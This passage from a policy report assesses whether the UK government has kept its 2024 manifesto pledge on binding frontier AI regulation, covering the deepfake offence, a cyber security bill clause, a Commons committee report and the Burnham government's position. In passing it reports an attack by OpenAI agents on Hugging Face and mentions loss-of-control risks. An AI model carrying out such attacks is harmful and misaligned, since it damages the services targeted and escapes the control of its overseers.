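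The Guardian's sources disagreed about how far the work had gone. One senior Labour figure said there were still no firm proposals for what the law would contain. Another, who had been briefed on the legislation, said officials had prepared a version months earlier and that Donald Trump's election had put it in doubt. Both could be right if officials had written a draft that ministers never approved. Either way, the government did not publish a text.

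The two newspapers described rather different laws. Making the softly worded Bletchley agreement binding would have been difficult, because the bill's drafters would have had to decide what companies must do. A requirement to hand over models is much clearer, and it would have met all four conditions in the pledge, provided the bill defined a large model by its power.

Compulsory testing by AISI would also have met the strongest reading of "independent oversight" and gone further than the disclosure Kyle had proposed in February 2024. Making AISI an arm's-length body would have given it some independence from ministers. But neither newspaper's account mentioned notice before training, information security or the release of companies' own test results. If the bill had passed in that form, Labour would have kept its manifesto pledge and delivered one of the four duties it had proposed in opposition.

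### The ban on sexually explicit deepfakes

Labour has largely kept the other promise in the manifesto sentence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to make it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to cause distress. Sexual images of children, including realistic fakes, were already illegal.

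The Act began as the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill, whose entry in the King's Speech briefing notes did not mention deepfakes. The Conservative peer Baroness Owen had pressed for the offence in her own bill, and the government agreed to include such an offence in the data bill. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, but the offence of creating an image did not take effect until February 2026, so anyone who made such an image in the months between could not be charged with it.

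Labour probably did not mean its pledge to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes to cover consensual ones, such as a digital sex scene that an actor has agreed to. But the manifesto did not mention consent, so a very literal reader could call a ban that exempts them incomplete. In January 2026 ministers also said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw "nudification" tools, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. That went beyond the manifesto, which promised only to ban creating the images.

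None of this counts towards the pledge on frontier AI, since the new offence requires nothing of a company training a frontier model.

### The October 2026 clause on AI companies

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", firms whose failure could seriously disrupt those services, and put duties on them directly. Ministers had not presented it as a frontier AI law.

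That began to change on 12 October 2026, when the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber attacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He mentioned reporting near misses and learning from AI incidents. In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked him what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

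The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith's critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a much broader power. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. This could happen even if the energy company had built its system on an open-weight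 model, whose weights anyone can download.

The two accounts are compatible, since ministers often take a wide power for a modest stated purpose. They lead to different answers on the pledge, however:

- **Legal duty:** the clause gives ministers powers, and companies would have new duties only once ministers used them. If the consultation led nowhere, nothing would change for a developer.
- **Developers:** on Smith's reading, the rules could reach them directly. The government's stated aim of understanding incidents could be met mostly through reports from the hospitals and power companies that use AI.
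- **Most powerful models:** what matters is whether an essential service depends on the model. An old, fairly weak model that helps run a water network could be covered, while a far more powerful one still in training might not be.
- **Safe development:** the bill is about keeping essential services secure. Some rules might make models safer, but only where a danger could disrupt those services.

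This approach would probably not cover the danger from Heron, the imaginary model that could help a beginner grow a pathogen. If no essential service used Heron, its developer would probably not be a critical supplier. Even if a hospital did use it, helping someone grow a pathogen is not a failure of the hospital's network. Ministers could not easily have widened the clause to cover such dangers, because an amendment must be relevant to the bill it changes.

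The clause does better on part of the stricter test. If Smith is right, the government could both order tests and carry them out, which is stronger oversight than Labour clearly promised in opposition. Incident reports would also give officials some of the "safety data" Kyle wanted. But the clause does not appear to require notice before training, and the bill's security rules are designed to keep services running rather than to stop thieves copying model weights. Regulations under the clause could therefore impose some of the duties Labour originally proposed without singling out the most powerful models.

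Smith's main complaint is about scrutiny, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The criticism is fair for such a wide power, especially when regulations would supply much of the detail later. If peers had accepted the clause, MPs could have debated it when the bill returned to the Commons and they considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Business Quarter still described the bill as progressing through Parliament on 28 November.

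Smith also worries that regulation will slow Britain's access to foreign models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law then, so the 7% must reflect other rules or commercial decisions. The higher European figure fits Smith's argument better, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from AI law, or how a narrow British duty to share test results would affect access.

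### The law proposed by the business committee

The most ambitious candidate is *Guardrails for growth*, a report that Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and recommends ways to close each one. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs.

The committee began taking evidence only five weeks before publication. Its first hearing, on 13 October, started with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs then put the former employees' evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

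The ten gaps overlap with about half of what Labour had proposed to do, or might have done, before the election:

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest Labour proposal, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Partly the capability threshold, though it only decided who had to report |
| Legal powers to obtain access to models | Independent oversight, if that meant outside testing |
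| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent oversight |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partly notice before training and information security |
| Evidence of safety before release | Safety tests and disclosure of results |
| Compulsory incident reporting | None, unless "safety data" included accidents |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None; Lucy Powell's licence came closest |
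| Safeguards for irreversible release | None, unless the security duty limited the publication of weights |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

Labour's duties were mostly about giving the government information before a model came out. They left gaps in what happens after someone finds a danger. An engineer may need protection to report it, officials may need to stop a release, and an injured person may need compensation. The committee found that officials lacked the power to halt deployment. With that power, they could have prevented Heron's launch.

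A requirement for evidence of safety before release could also go further than Kyle, who wanted to see companies' results, good or bad. A company can show that its model is safe enough only if somebody has defined which harms are acceptable, and the committee found that Britain has not done so. This was one of the main difficulties with Powell's licence, and any law that made release depend on the evidence would face it too.

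The committee thinks no single approach is sufficient, so it recommends a combination that includes targeted legislation, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would meet the pledge's conditions if it covered the most powerful models, even if it also covered weaker ones. A law that closed most of the ten gaps would also pass the stricter test, provided it required advance notice of training, which the committee does not name among the gaps.

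Ministers could keep the manifesto pledge without accepting the whole package, by passing a short Act that requires developers of the most powerful models to let AISI test them before release. This would also be closer than the full package to the bill Labour reportedly planned in 2024. But AISI could find a serious danger and still have no power to act on it, which is one of the weaknesses the committee sees in voluntary cooperation.

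Foreign companies remain a problem for any version of the pledge. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most frontier models.

Select committees can recommend laws but cannot make ministers introduce them. The government normally replies within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

### The position under Andy Burnham

By the start of December 2026 no law in force met the four conditions. The committee stated in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The day before the committee reported, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

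Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has made AI safety more prominent without promising a frontier AI bill. At the United Nations on 22 September, he committed the government to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Like Labour's pledge, this commitment concerns the safe development of the most powerful models. It also echoes the duties on security and disclosure, but it leaves out the word "binding".

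In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and a standard binds companies only if a law or contract requires them to follow it. The institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If so, advance notice of training and security during training matter more now than when Labour proposed them.

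Narayan likewise announced no frontier AI bill in his statement of 12 October. He said that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks, the argument Labour had made for a law while in opposition. The measures he described were mainly work by the government itself. AISI now had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Officials would plan their response to serious incidents involving AI agents and extend a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software. These measures may well reduce the danger, but they impose no duty on developers.

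A new AI Taskforce, reporting directly to Burnham, leads the wider work. Its chairman is Lord Vallance, who in July 2024 promised the Lords a law on frontier developers.

Ministers appear to want international agreement before a domestic frontier law, although Narayan's statement does not set that order. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the business committee has asked for evidence on using it to secure a global convention on AI safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to join.

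A global agreement is worth seeking because it could reach developers that British law cannot, and it would lessen the fear that companies might keep their best models out of Britain. But it could take years, and California, New York and the EU have all put duties on frontier developers without waiting for one. A treaty would also not keep the pledge by itself, because treaties bind governments and do not change domestic law in Britain until Parliament legislates. Ministers would still need an Act, or regulations under an existing one, to bind companies.

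Burnham is no more legally bound by the manifesto than Starmer was. Labour promised a European referendum under Tony Blair, and Stuart Wheeler sued over that promise after Gordon Brown had taken over. The court rejected his case for reasons that would have applied equally to Blair.

Politically, the pledge still belongs to the party. Voters elect MPs rather than a prime minister, and Burnham governs with the majority Labour won on the 2024 manifesto. When Rishi Sunak took office in 2022 without an election, he said the Conservatives' 2019 mandate did not belong to any one person and that their manifesto was at the heart of it. In 2017 the Conservative chancellor Philip Hammond withdrew a rise in National Insurance for self-employed people within a week of announcing it, after critics, including his own MPs, said it broke a manifesto promise made under David Cameron, the previous prime minister.

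A change of prime minister does not cancel a manifesto. New leaders do drop their predecessors' policies, and Burnham could argue that AI has changed too much since 2024 for the pledge to be a good guide, but he would have to make that case openly. The Salisbury convention should still protect a bill that carries out the pledge, because the convention applies to the governing party's manifesto whoever leads the party. Unless Burnham calls an early election, he has until Parliament dissolves in July 2029 to pass such a bill.
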